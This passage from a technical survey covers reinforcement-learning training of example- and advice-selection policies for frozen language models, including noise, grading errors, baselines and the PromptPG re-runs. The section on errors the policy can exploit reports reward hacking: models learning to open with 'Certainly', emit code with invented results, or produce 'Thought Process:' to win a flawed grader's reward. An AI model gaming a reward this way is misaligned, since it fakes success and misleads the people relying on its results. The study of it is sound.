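$$\frac{k}{m}\Big(0.02 + \frac{0.12}{k}\Big) = \frac{0.12 + 0.02k}{m}.$$

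For a fixed number of queries, the variance is lowest with one query per action. With 80 queries, it is 0.00175 for $k = 1$ query per action and 0.0025 for $k = 4$. Repeating queries for the same action averages out the randomness of the answers. Sampling a new action for each query does this equally well and also averages out the randomness in the choice of action.

The result changes if actions are expensive. Let $c_a$ be the cost of producing an action and $c_q$ the cost of a query. The best number of queries per action is then $\sqrt{6\,c_a/c_q}$, where 6 is the ratio of 0.12 to 0.02. PromptPG's linear layer produces actions at almost no cost, so it should query once. If a language model writes long advice, the advice might cost as much as the query, and two or three queries per piece of advice would then give 14% less variance than one query for the same money. Repeat queries can also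 be cheaper than first queries because the prompt is identical.

Scarlatos and Lan suggest self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, as a remedy for the frozen model's errors. This changes the objective as well as the noise. If at least two of three answers must be right, the success rates in the running example become 0.97, 0.65 and 0.22. Because these rates are further apart than the original ones, about 4 samples instead of 7 reduce the noise to the size of the gradient, but each sample now requires three queries.

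Caching the frozen model's answers saves queries but can make the noise permanent. Scarlatos and Lan stored each answer and reused it whenever the same prompt came up again. This is harmless if the model is deterministic, but otherwise the first sampled answer determines the reward every time the prompt recurs. In the running example, there is a 3% chance that the first answer after A is wrong and the first after C is right. In that case, the program would learn that C always works and A never does, and further training on that question would not correct the mistake.

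### Why temperature 0 does not make answers repeatable

If the frozen model always gave the same answer to the same input, $q$ would be 0 or 1 for every action and the second part of the variance would be zero. In practice, setting the temperature to 0 often fails to make the answers identical, even though the model should then always pick the most probable next token.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to server load, and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the order of additions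 depends on how many requests there are. The same set of requests gives the same result every time, but no customer controls what the others send. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap their order, and all later text then follows from a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the server load, all 1,000 answers were the same. Anyone who hosts the frozen model can use such software, but a customer of a commercial API has to use whatever the provider runs. The software is slower. A test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS's *Towards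 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared the top-ranked token at 32,640 positions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the token changed at 320 positions, or about 1%. It never changed in 32-bit arithmetic, or when they ran each text alone twice. The changes add up over a long answer, and 53.8% of generated solutions to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Fine-tuning that widened the gap between the top two tokens lowered this to 38.1%. The effect disappeared on their hardware at a length of exactly 512 tokens, so a developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the model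 was deterministic.

Different texts often contain the same final answer, so these figures overstate the noise in the reward. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy varied between runs by up to 15%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation questions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Longer answers were less stable.

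Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the variation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point.

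For training, the most useful measurement is how often the grade changes between identical runs. *WatchPoint*, a benchmark for web development, happens to provide this measurement because two of its configurations were identical up to the first attempt, so any difference there was noise. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that, at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail with one coding model, and 12.7% switched with a second. Two independent runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so half the disagreement rate estimates the frozen model's contribution to the reward variance. That gives about 0.06, a third of the 0.18 in the running example. These were coding tasks with long outputs, and short answers should vary less.

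### Models without a temperature setting

Many newer models, including Claude 5 Sonnet, don't offer temperature 0. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, required a temperature of at least 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that some reasoning models don't support temperature 0 when reasoning is on. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested nine hosted models with no temperature control.

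It isn't clear how much the temperature setting matters. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave 65% of students the same total mark in all five runs, while GPT-5 did so for only 13%. But these are different models, and there were only 23 students. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent identical prompts twice. GPT-5's two answers matched 93.7% of the time, close to GPT-4.1's 96.4%, but GPT-5-mini's matched only 75.1% of the time. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 was no more consistent than the nine models without the setting. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the temperature. A developer can measure consistency on a particular task by sending a few hundred prompts twice and counting how many grades change.

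Rounding errors in the frozen model vary with server load, which does not depend on the policy's parameters, so they only add noise. Rounding errors in the policy are worse, because they bias the gradient when the software that samples advice and the software that computes its probability round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a language model without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the mismatch with importance weights, and also when the two programs' results matched exactly.

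### Random grading errors

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let $f_+$ and $f_-$ be the probabilities of these errors. The probability that the grader accepts the frozen model's answer is then

$$\tilde q(x,a) = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,q(x,a).$$

If neither error rate depends on the action, the constant $f_+$ drops out of the gradient because the score averages to zero. This leaves the true gradient multiplied by $1 - f_+ - f_-$. With error rates of 10% each, the gradient in the running example shrinks from (0.1, 0, −0.1) to (0.08, 0, −0.08). Its direction is still correct, but reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes 12 samples instead of 7.

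Real graders can be much worse than that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in language model training. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The gradient would shrink to 90% of its error-free size with the rule-based checker and to 50% with the language model, and the number of samples in the running example would rise from 7 to about 9 and 30, respectively.

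If the factor $1 - f_+ - f_-$ is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and confirmed it by training a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with artificially corrupted grades. Accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that as long as the factor is positive, grading errors slow training but do not lower the final accuracy.

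Real training runs are finite, however, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors also lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. They also report that false positives are more harmful than false negatives at the same factor. With a factor of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 with correct grades.

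How the errors fall within a batch also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that applying noise to all of a question's answers at once lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a coding benchmark by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20%. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 3.0 to 4.7 points from flipping 10% of individual grades. GRPO's standardisation probably explains the difference. If all the answers to a question are correct, flipping every grade still leaves them equal, so the question has no effect. Flipping a single grade creates a false difference between them, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies it.

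False negatives can also hide real differences between correct and incorrect answers. *TinyV* (2025) found that false negatives increased the share of questions on which every answer was graded wrong, especially early in training. Suppose a frozen model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time. The probability that eight sampled answers are all wrong is 0.43, but if the grader rejects 40% of correct answers, the probability that all eight are graded wrong rises to 0.61. When all eight receive the same reward, subtracting a leave-one-out baseline gives zero for each, so the question contributes no gradient.

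If the error rates are known, the program can replace each grade $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r - f_+)/(1 - f_+ - f_-)$, which on average equals the true reward. With plain REINFORCE, though, subtracting $f_+$ only changes the baseline, and the division only changes the learning rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a published correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction does more when error rates differ between questions, because without it each question's gradient shrinks by a different factor, and the policy learns mostly from the questions that the grader grades accurately.

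A language-model grader may also grade the same answer differently each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends at least five gradings for published leaderboards. For training, the earlier argument about repeated queries applies. If grading takes about as much compute as answering, a new action is more useful than a second grading of an old one.

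### Errors that the policy can exploit

Grading errors are far more harmful when they depend on the action. In the running example, suppose candidate A leads the frozen model to write answers in an unusual format, and the grader rejects 40% of the correct ones. Candidate C leads the model to write vague answers, and the grader accepts half of the wrong ones. The grader makes no errors on answers after candidate B.

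| Candidate | True success rate | Success rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The ranking is now reversed. As the policy learns to choose C, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while the true accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The grader's overall error rates do not predict this drop in accuracy. At the start, it rejects 20% of all correct answers and accepts 29% of all wrong ones, so the factor $1 - f_+ - f_-$ is 0.51, about the same as for the language-model grader above.

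The official answer checker for PromptPG's benchmark made errors that might depend on the action. The benchmark includes multiple-choice questions about tables, and Scarlatos and Lan found that the checker, which searches for text patterns, produced both false positives and false negatives on these. The worked examples in a prompt influence how the frozen model phrases its choice, so a pattern that handles some phrasings better than others would reward some examples unfairly. Scarlatos and Lan wrote their own checker and retrained PromptPG with it. They think the corrected code explains most of the difference between their PromptPG results and the published ones.

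Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by deliberately building them into a grader. They trained two language models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and, after a delay, learned as usual. False positives did more damage. A grader that accepted any answer close to the correct one soon accepted nearly every answer, which left the models little to learn from.

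In two other runs, the grader accepted any text that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did most of the arithmetic, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write program code followed by an invented result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader. Even an error that is very rare at first can reduce accuracy this much.

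A frozen model cannot learn such habits, but a policy can learn to induce them. A policy that writes free-form advice could instruct the frozen model to begin with "Certainly". A policy that chooses two examples out of 20 can exploit only the errors that some pair of examples triggers. Free-form advice is powerful because it is less restricted, but this also makes a good grader more important. Language-model graders look especially risky here. Gupta and Joshi describe one that could be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

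Many natural errors are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass, and the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow. According to Gupta and Joshi, these weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out tasks. To exploit a weak test, a model has to write programs that fail in exactly the way that test misses, which is harder to learn than a single word that earns the reward.

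The best precaution is to check the grader on answers the policy produces, early and late in training, and separately for the actions it chooses most. *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step. The recheck only helps with false negatives, and the second grader may introduce false positives.

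### Rewards by degrees

A right-or-wrong reward discards a lot of information about the answer. Graded rewards keep more of it and tend to be less noisy. For any reward between 0 and 1 with average $\mu$, the variance is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, and only a reward that is always 0 or 1 reaches this maximum. But each graded reward also pays the policy for something other than a correct answer:

| Reward | What the frozen model's interface must return | What else it rewards |
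|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Text | Answers that the grader misjudges |
| F1 | Text | Near misses |
| Probability of the reference answer | Probability of a text supplied by the caller | Matching the reference wording |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | The same | Small gains on almost hopeless questions |
| RetICL's confidence reward | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Predictable solutions |

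F1, the word-overlap score from Active Question Answering, gives 0.4 to "dirty dancing" when the correct answer is "dirty rotten scoundrels". An action that always produces "rotten scoundrels" gets 0.8. Another that produces the full title half the time and nonsense otherwise averages 0.5, although only this action ever produces the exact answer.

Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward avoids most of the noise from swapped tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) documents that token probabilities vary slightly with the batch size and GPU. A shift of one percentage point in the answer's probability changes this reward by only 0.01, but it can flip a right-or-wrong reward. The probability reward can also match human labels well. Gupta and Joshi cite an agreement of about 0.90 for RLPR's average of token probabilities on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based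 checker, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The reward is still too low for correct paraphrases.

The log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, has no lower limit, so a few questions where that probability is close to zero can dominate a batch. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the reward, whereas raising it from 50% to 90% adds only 0.59.

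RetICL averages the usual correctness reward of 1 or −1 with a confidence score of $2c - 1$, where $c$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the frozen model's solution. Scarlatos and Lan reason that a correct solution with a high probability is less likely to be a lucky guess, and that an incorrect solution with a high probability may be sound apart from a small mistake.

A correct solution always earns more than a wrong one under this formula. The same isn't true of actions. The expected reward for an action is

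$$\tfrac12(2q - 1) + \tfrac12(2\bar c - 1) = q + \bar c - 1,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$. A percentage point of confidence is thus worth exactly as much as a percentage point of accuracy. An action with 60% accuracy and a confidence of 0.95 earns 0.55, and beats one with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80, which earns 0.50. In Scarlatos and Lan's tests, removing the confidence reward lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on each of two datasets. With 1,000 and 1,319 test questions, differences of that size could be chance.

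The choice of reward may depend first on whether the frozen model returns the probabilities of its generated text. Scarlatos and Lan note that *gpt-3.5-turbo* and *gpt-4*, which were newer than the model they used, did not, so the confidence reward could not be computed with either.

### When the provider changes the model

A model behind an API stays frozen only until the provider changes it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may release a new version under the same name, and adds that OpenAI returns a *system_fingerprint* identifier to help customers track such changes.

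If the frozen model is updated during training, new samples immediately give unbiased estimates of the new gradient, so a program that uses each answer only once needs no changes. Cached rewards, however, still come from the old model, and importance weights don't fix this because they correct only for changes in the policy. A stored baseline, such as a running success rate for each question, causes no bias but fits the new rewards poorly until it catches up.

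The timing of an update to the model also matters. Suppose the policy in the running example already chooses A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each. If an update then swaps the success rates of A and C, accuracy drops from 0.89 to 0.31, and recovery is slow because the policy rarely tries C. Restarting from the uniform policy would be better, since it has an accuracy of 0.60 and a much larger gradient. The same applies when a provider retires the model and the developer has to move to its successor. The old policy may still be a good starting point, but only if the two models respond well to similar actions.

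A frozen model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing a few answers isn't enough to detect an unannounced update. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an untrained model answered the same geometry problem twice at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The two solutions were identical for 1,523 characters before they diverged, and the second was wrong. A more reliable test is to send a fixed set of questions and actions at regular intervals and compare the success rates. With 1,000 queries per round and accuracy around 80%, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop of 5 points but not one of 2. Developers can avoid unannounced updates by downloading the model's weights and running it themselves.

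## Settling too early on a few actions: the PromptPG evidence

A policy can favour the wrong action even though the language model is frozen. If a mediocre action happens to earn a few rewards early in training, it can become so probable that the policy rarely tries anything else. This may have happened to PromptPG, which did well in its original tests but poorly when other researchers reran it.

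### How one lucky answer tilts the policy

Take the running example with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. The policy starts at 1/3 for each candidate and draws B, and the frozen model happens to answer correctly. The update is B's score, (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which raises B's probability from 0.33 to 0.58. A baseline of 0.6 shrinks the update to 0.4 times the score, so B's probability rises only to 0.43. Wrong answers make a difference too:

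| B's probability after one draw of B | No baseline | Baseline of 0.6 | Rewards of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (60% of the time) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer (40%) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Without a baseline, only draws of A and C can lower B's probability. On the first step, the updates to B's parameter still average to zero, but the second draw comes from the updated policy. If the first update raised B's probability, the policy now draws B 58% of the time and A only 21%, which leaves fewer chances to reinforce A, the better action.

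After three correct answers in a row with B, the probabilities are 0.80 for B and 0.10 for A, and the true gradient for $\theta_A$ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.03. With a baseline of 0.6, B reaches only 0.58 after the same three answers, about the same as after one correct answer without a baseline.

### Baselines and premature convergence

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They simulated a choice between three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimises variance. Variance is quadratic in the baseline, so both gave equally noisy estimates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one ended on the action worth 0.7.

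They also proved that the variance-minimising baseline can leave a policy on the wrong action forever in a case where a noisier baseline would not. The running example shows why. At probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the variance-minimising baseline is 0.51. B succeeds 60% of the time, which is above this baseline, so drawing B tends to make B more likely. The average reward, 0.81, is a noisier baseline, but it is above B's success rate, so drawing B tends to make B less likely.

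These proofs mostly concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that the variance of this method is unbounded with or without a baseline, and that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

Plain REINFORCE is safer because its updates shrink as the policy becomes confident. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE with a softmax policy, no baseline and any constant learning rate eventually reaches the best action with probability 1, provided no two actions have the same average reward. If the policy kept drawing one action, that action's probability would approach 1 so slowly that the policy would be certain to draw another at some point.

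The proof doesn't limit how long convergence can take, though, and PromptPG makes at most 240 updates. Chung and colleagues found that plain policy gradient with a negative baseline could still stay near a bad policy for a long time. The theorem also assumes a separate parameter for each action and plain gradient steps, whereas PromptPG shares one linear layer across all examples and uses Adam. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to shared linear features, but only under extra conditions.

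A single baseline for all questions causes a further problem. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that learns in several environments at once, which correspond to questions here. In an easy environment, even poor actions earn more than the shared baseline, so training reinforces them, while in a hard one even the best action can earn less than the baseline. In the paper's simulations, policies trained with no baseline, a shared baseline and separate baselines all approach the best action in the long run, but they differed widely after 100 updates.

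PromptPG's rewards of 1 and −1 are equivalent, up to scale, to rewards of 1 and 0 with a shared baseline of 0.5. GPT-3 answered about 63% of the test problems correctly with two random examples, so an ordinary pair earned an average reward of about 0.26. Because this average is positive, drawing such a pair tended to raise its probability, whether or not it was better than the alternatives. Adam may have weakened this effect because it adapts its step sizes. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a baseline made REINFORCE much more stable with plain gradient steps but made much less difference with adaptive step sizes.

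### Entropy regularisation

A program can also discourage early settling by rewarding the policy for staying random. Entropy measures this randomness:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The policy's entropy $H$ is zero if the policy always chooses the same action, and $\log K$ if it chooses uniformly among $K$ actions. Entropy regularisation adds $c\,H$ to the expected reward, where $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. With a short list of candidates, the program can compute the bonus and its gradient exactly, without querying the language model.

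Suppose that by chance the policy has reached (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With $c = 0.1$, the bonus adds 0.017 to the gradient for $\theta_A$, and the reward adds 0.03. At (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the bonus adds 0.0045 and the reward only 0.003, so the bonus matters most relative to the reward when the policy has nearly stopped exploring. However, the bonus adds the same amount to the gradient for $\theta_C$ as for $\theta_A$, because it depends only on the probabilities.

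The bonus also changes the objective. For a single question, the policy that maximises $J + cH$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{q(x,a)/c}$. In the running example, this gives:

| Strength $c$ | Probability of A at the optimum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.713 |

A strong bonus therefore lowers accuracy even if training goes perfectly. The program can reduce $c$ as training proceeds or, at test time, take the most probable action, which is still A in every row. A penalty for drifting from a uniform starting policy has the same effect as an entropy bonus, because it is proportional to $\log K - H$.

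PromptPG's published algorithm has neither a separate baseline nor an entropy bonus, although the later DI-engine version has the bonus.

### PromptPG's original results

*Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning* tested PromptPG on TabMWP, a set of school mathematics problems about tables. The test set has 7,686 problems. PromptPG and random selection each put two worked examples in the prompt, and each ran three times with the same three random seeds:

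| Accuracy (%) | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 59.85 | 63.52 | 65.39 | 62.92 |
| PromptPG | 68.85 | 65.63 | 70.22 | 68.23 |

PromptPG scored higher in all three comparisons, by 2.1 to 9.0 points. A paired t-test on three differences this uneven gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the average gain of 5.3 points is quite uncertain. More test problems would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of the variation comes from the random draws of examples and from training.

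Accuracy rose most on problems with decimal answers, from 63.6% to 74.2%, and on yes-or-no questions, from 61.2% to 72.8%. It did not rise on problems whose answer was text from the table.

Lu and colleagues compared more selection methods on 1,000 development questions, again with three trials each:

| How the two examples were chosen | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.2 | 4.01 |
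| Best two candidates, fixed for all questions | 66.9 | 0.00 |
| Same answer type as the question | 67.9 | 0.38 |
| Longest question text | 68.2 | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbour | 68.2 | 0.29 |
| PromptPG | 70.9 | 1.27 |

Nearest-neighbour selection picks the examples whose text is most similar to the question. PromptPG beat it by 2.7 points, but choosing the examples with the most words did as well as nearest neighbour. Half of PromptPG's advantage over random selection therefore seems to be achievable without training.

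Comparing PromptPG with the fixed pair, the two candidates that gave the highest accuracy when used alone, helps show whether it had settled on a few examples. PromptPG scored 4.0 points higher, which suggests that it adapted its choice to the question. But it could instead have settled on a better fixed pair, since the two examples that work best alone may not be the best combination.

The experiments with more data are easier to reconcile with early settling. Beyond the peak at around 160 training problems, accuracy fell and varied more across the four runs at each size. More problems mean more updates, so if each run settles on whichever examples happened to do well early on, different runs would end up preferring different examples. Accuracy also rose and then fell as the candidate pool grew. Lu and colleagues suggest that a small pool covers too few types of problem, while a large one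 makes the best policy hard to find. Early settling would make a large pool worse, because a policy that settles after a few dozen updates leaves more of the pool untried.

### The re-run with another frozen model

Scarlatos and Lan reran PromptPG as a comparison for their own method, RetICL. RetICL uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of the sequence it reads. The LSTM reads the question and any examples already chosen, and its memory determines the probability of choosing each remaining example. They trained RetICL with PPO, a learned baseline and an entropy bonus, on 5,000 problems with 200 candidate examples. At test time it could choose from the entire training set. The frozen model was OpenAI's Codex.

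They used TabMWP, GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) and QASC (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the number of distinct examples that each method used across the whole test set:

| Dataset | Random | Nearest neighbour | PromptPG | LSTM classifier | RetICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 72.04 (11,203) | 88.95 (10,003) | 73.43 (7) | 77.21 (13) | 88.58 (407) |
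| GSM8K | 57.19 (2,153) | 59.74 (1,883) | 56.94 (8) | 64.82 (4) | 66.11 (97) |
| QASC | 70.41 (1,635) | 61.99 (964) | 73.65 (2) | 69.65 (8) | 76.13 (135) |

PromptPG was only 1.4 points better than random selection on TabMWP and slightly worse on GSM8K. On QASC it gave every question the same two examples, yet it beat random selection by 3.2 points and nearest neighbour by 11.7. Examples very similar to the question hurt performance on QASC because the frozen model sometimes copied their answers.

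Nearest neighbour did so well on TabMWP because many of the dataset's problems differ only in names and numbers. With the whole training set available, it could often find a near-copy of the question with a worked solution. A random pool of 20, like the one in PromptPG's original tests, would rarely contain one. But pool size doesn't explain PromptPG's whole deficit. When Scarlatos and Lan limited RetICL to 0.1% of the training examples, about 23 for TabMWP, it kept at least 90% of its accuracy. That left its accuracy at around 80%, compared with PromptPG's 73%.

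Scarlatos and Lan's corrected grading can't explain all of the disagreement with the original results, because it fixed errors only in multiple-choice problems. In the original tests, PromptPG gained 5.4 points on free-text problems, which make up three quarters of the dataset, and 5.0 points on multiple-choice ones. The re-run also used a different frozen model and prompt style. Chance may also have contributed, since a gain of 1.4 points is not far below the smallest of the three original gains.

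### Did the policy settle, or did greedy selection hide its variety?

The re-run chose only seven different examples across 7,686 questions, but this alone doesn't show that the policy had stopped exploring. The re-run took the highest-scoring examples for each question, which can produce a short list even from a policy that is still quite random. For example, a policy that gave examples A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on every question would always choose A at test time, although it would sample all three during training.

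PromptPG's design makes such overlap more likely. Because $h(x)$ includes the constant $b$, each example's score $h(e)\cdot h(x)$ contains a term, $h(e)\cdot b$, that is the same for every question. If that term is large, the same examples score highest for almost every question.

The LSTM classifier also shows that a method can end up using only a few examples without settling on them early. Scarlatos and Lan trained it on 20 random prompts per training problem to predict whether a prompt would lead to a correct answer. Its predictions did not affect which prompts it was trained on, so lucky early rewards could not make it train on the same examples more often. At test time, it chose the examples with the highest predicted success and used only 13, 4 and 8 distinct examples on the three datasets.

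Some researchers consider it a success when a selector uses few of the available examples. In *Large Language Models Know What Makes Exemplary Contexts*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a selector for a frozen Llama-3-8B with PPO and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The selector takes the model's internal states as input, so it would not work through an ordinary API. It used only 1.2% of the candidate pool on a sentiment task and 8.0% on a logical entailment task, which they take as a sign that it had found the most representative examples. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.3% on the sentiment task and from 68.6% to 75.8% on the entailment task.

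The best evidence for early settling comes from variants of RetICL, all trained on 1,000 problems and all using greedy selection at test time:

| Training method | TabMWP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with entropy bonus | 87.30 (159) | 65.96 (34) |
| PPO without entropy bonus | 79.90 (15) | 62.77 (6) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 85.30 (104) | 66.19 (5) |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 74.90 (6) | 61.94 (14) |

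Every variant used greedy selection, so it can't explain these differences. On TabMWP, removing the baseline from REINFORCE cut the number of distinct examples from 104 to 6 and lowered accuracy by 10.4 points. The resulting 74.9% with 6 examples is close to PromptPG's 73.4% with 7. A baseline also reduces noise, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of early settling. But removing the entropy bonus, which doesn't make the reward less noisy, had a similar effect.

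GSM8K is a warning against judging a policy by the number of examples it uses. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE raised accuracy there by 4.3 points while the number of distinct examples fell from 14 to 5. A handful of good examples may be all that GSM8K needs, whereas TabMWP has many recurring problem types and benefits from matching examples. (Active Question Answering likewise improved while nearly all its rewrites came to share an opening.)

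Early settling therefore probably contributed to PromptPG's poor result on TabMWP, but its short list of examples is weak evidence on its own. A developer can check for early settling by logging the policy's entropy $H$ on each question during training. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of actions the policy still chooses among. In the running example, it starts at 3 and falls to 1.9 when the probabilities reach (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If it drops close to 1 within the first few epochs and the most probable actions differ between random seeds, the policy has probably settled too early. A low value late in training is harmless if the policy has learned to choose different examples for different questions.

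### Less to gain on stronger models

Even a policy that explores well can gain only as much as the choice of examples affects performance. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found a large effect for GPT-2. Among 30 random sets of four examples, the best and worst differed by more than 30 points on each of four text-classification tasks.

They trained a selector with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible choice instead of following a policy gradient. The selector learned from 2,000 randomly composed prompts, so its choices could not narrow its training data. On tasks it had trained on, it raised average accuracy from 59.6% with random examples to 71.4%. Drawing ten random sets of examples and keeping the one that scored best on a validation set reached a slightly higher 72.5%. On tasks it had not seen, the selector gained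 5.8 points.

The gain shrank to about one point on Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and results were mixed on the larger Babbage and Curie. Training on GPT-3 would have taken too many queries, so Zhang and colleagues used selectors trained on GPT-2. Some of the decline may come from the change of model, since examples that suit GPT-2 may not suit GPT-3.

A later test avoids that problem, because its selection methods were not trained on a weaker model's answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared several ways of choosing examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Recent models mostly did no better with eight worked examples than with none, and sometimes did worse. The paper concludes that examples now serve mainly to show the model how to format its answer. It did not test a selector trained with REINFORCE, but if even well-chosen examples barely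 change accuracy, such a selector could not improve it much.

Training also needs many more samples when the actions have similar success rates. Suppose a stronger model raised the success rates in the running example to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. The best possible policy would gain one percentage point over random selection. Even with an ideal baseline, reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about 1,700 samples instead of 7.

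Researchers are still developing trained selectors for other kinds of input. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), for example, uses Q-learning to choose examples for models that process images as well as text. The results on mathematics are also weak evidence about other kinds of action. Asawa and colleagues used written advice to raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations by 18 points, so a policy can still have much to learn with a strong frozen model when its actions supply something the model lacks.

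## How many queries training takes and how to need fewer

Training budgets range from a few thousand queries to several million. A large share of those queries can be useless for training the policy because every answer to a question gets the same grade.

### Budgets in queries and dollars

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a query with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs $0.056. At that price, the reported budgets would come to:

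| System | Training queries | Cost at $0.056 each |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPG | at most 4,800 | $269 |
| BDPL, cap | 8,000 | $448 |
| BDPL, convergence | within 12,000 | $672 |
| Advisor Models, estimate | 32,000 | $1,792 |
| Active Question Answering | 6.4 million | $358,400 |

Buck and colleagues paid no API fees for Active Question Answering because they ran the answerer themselves. They sent about 2 million more queries to train the network that picks the best answer.

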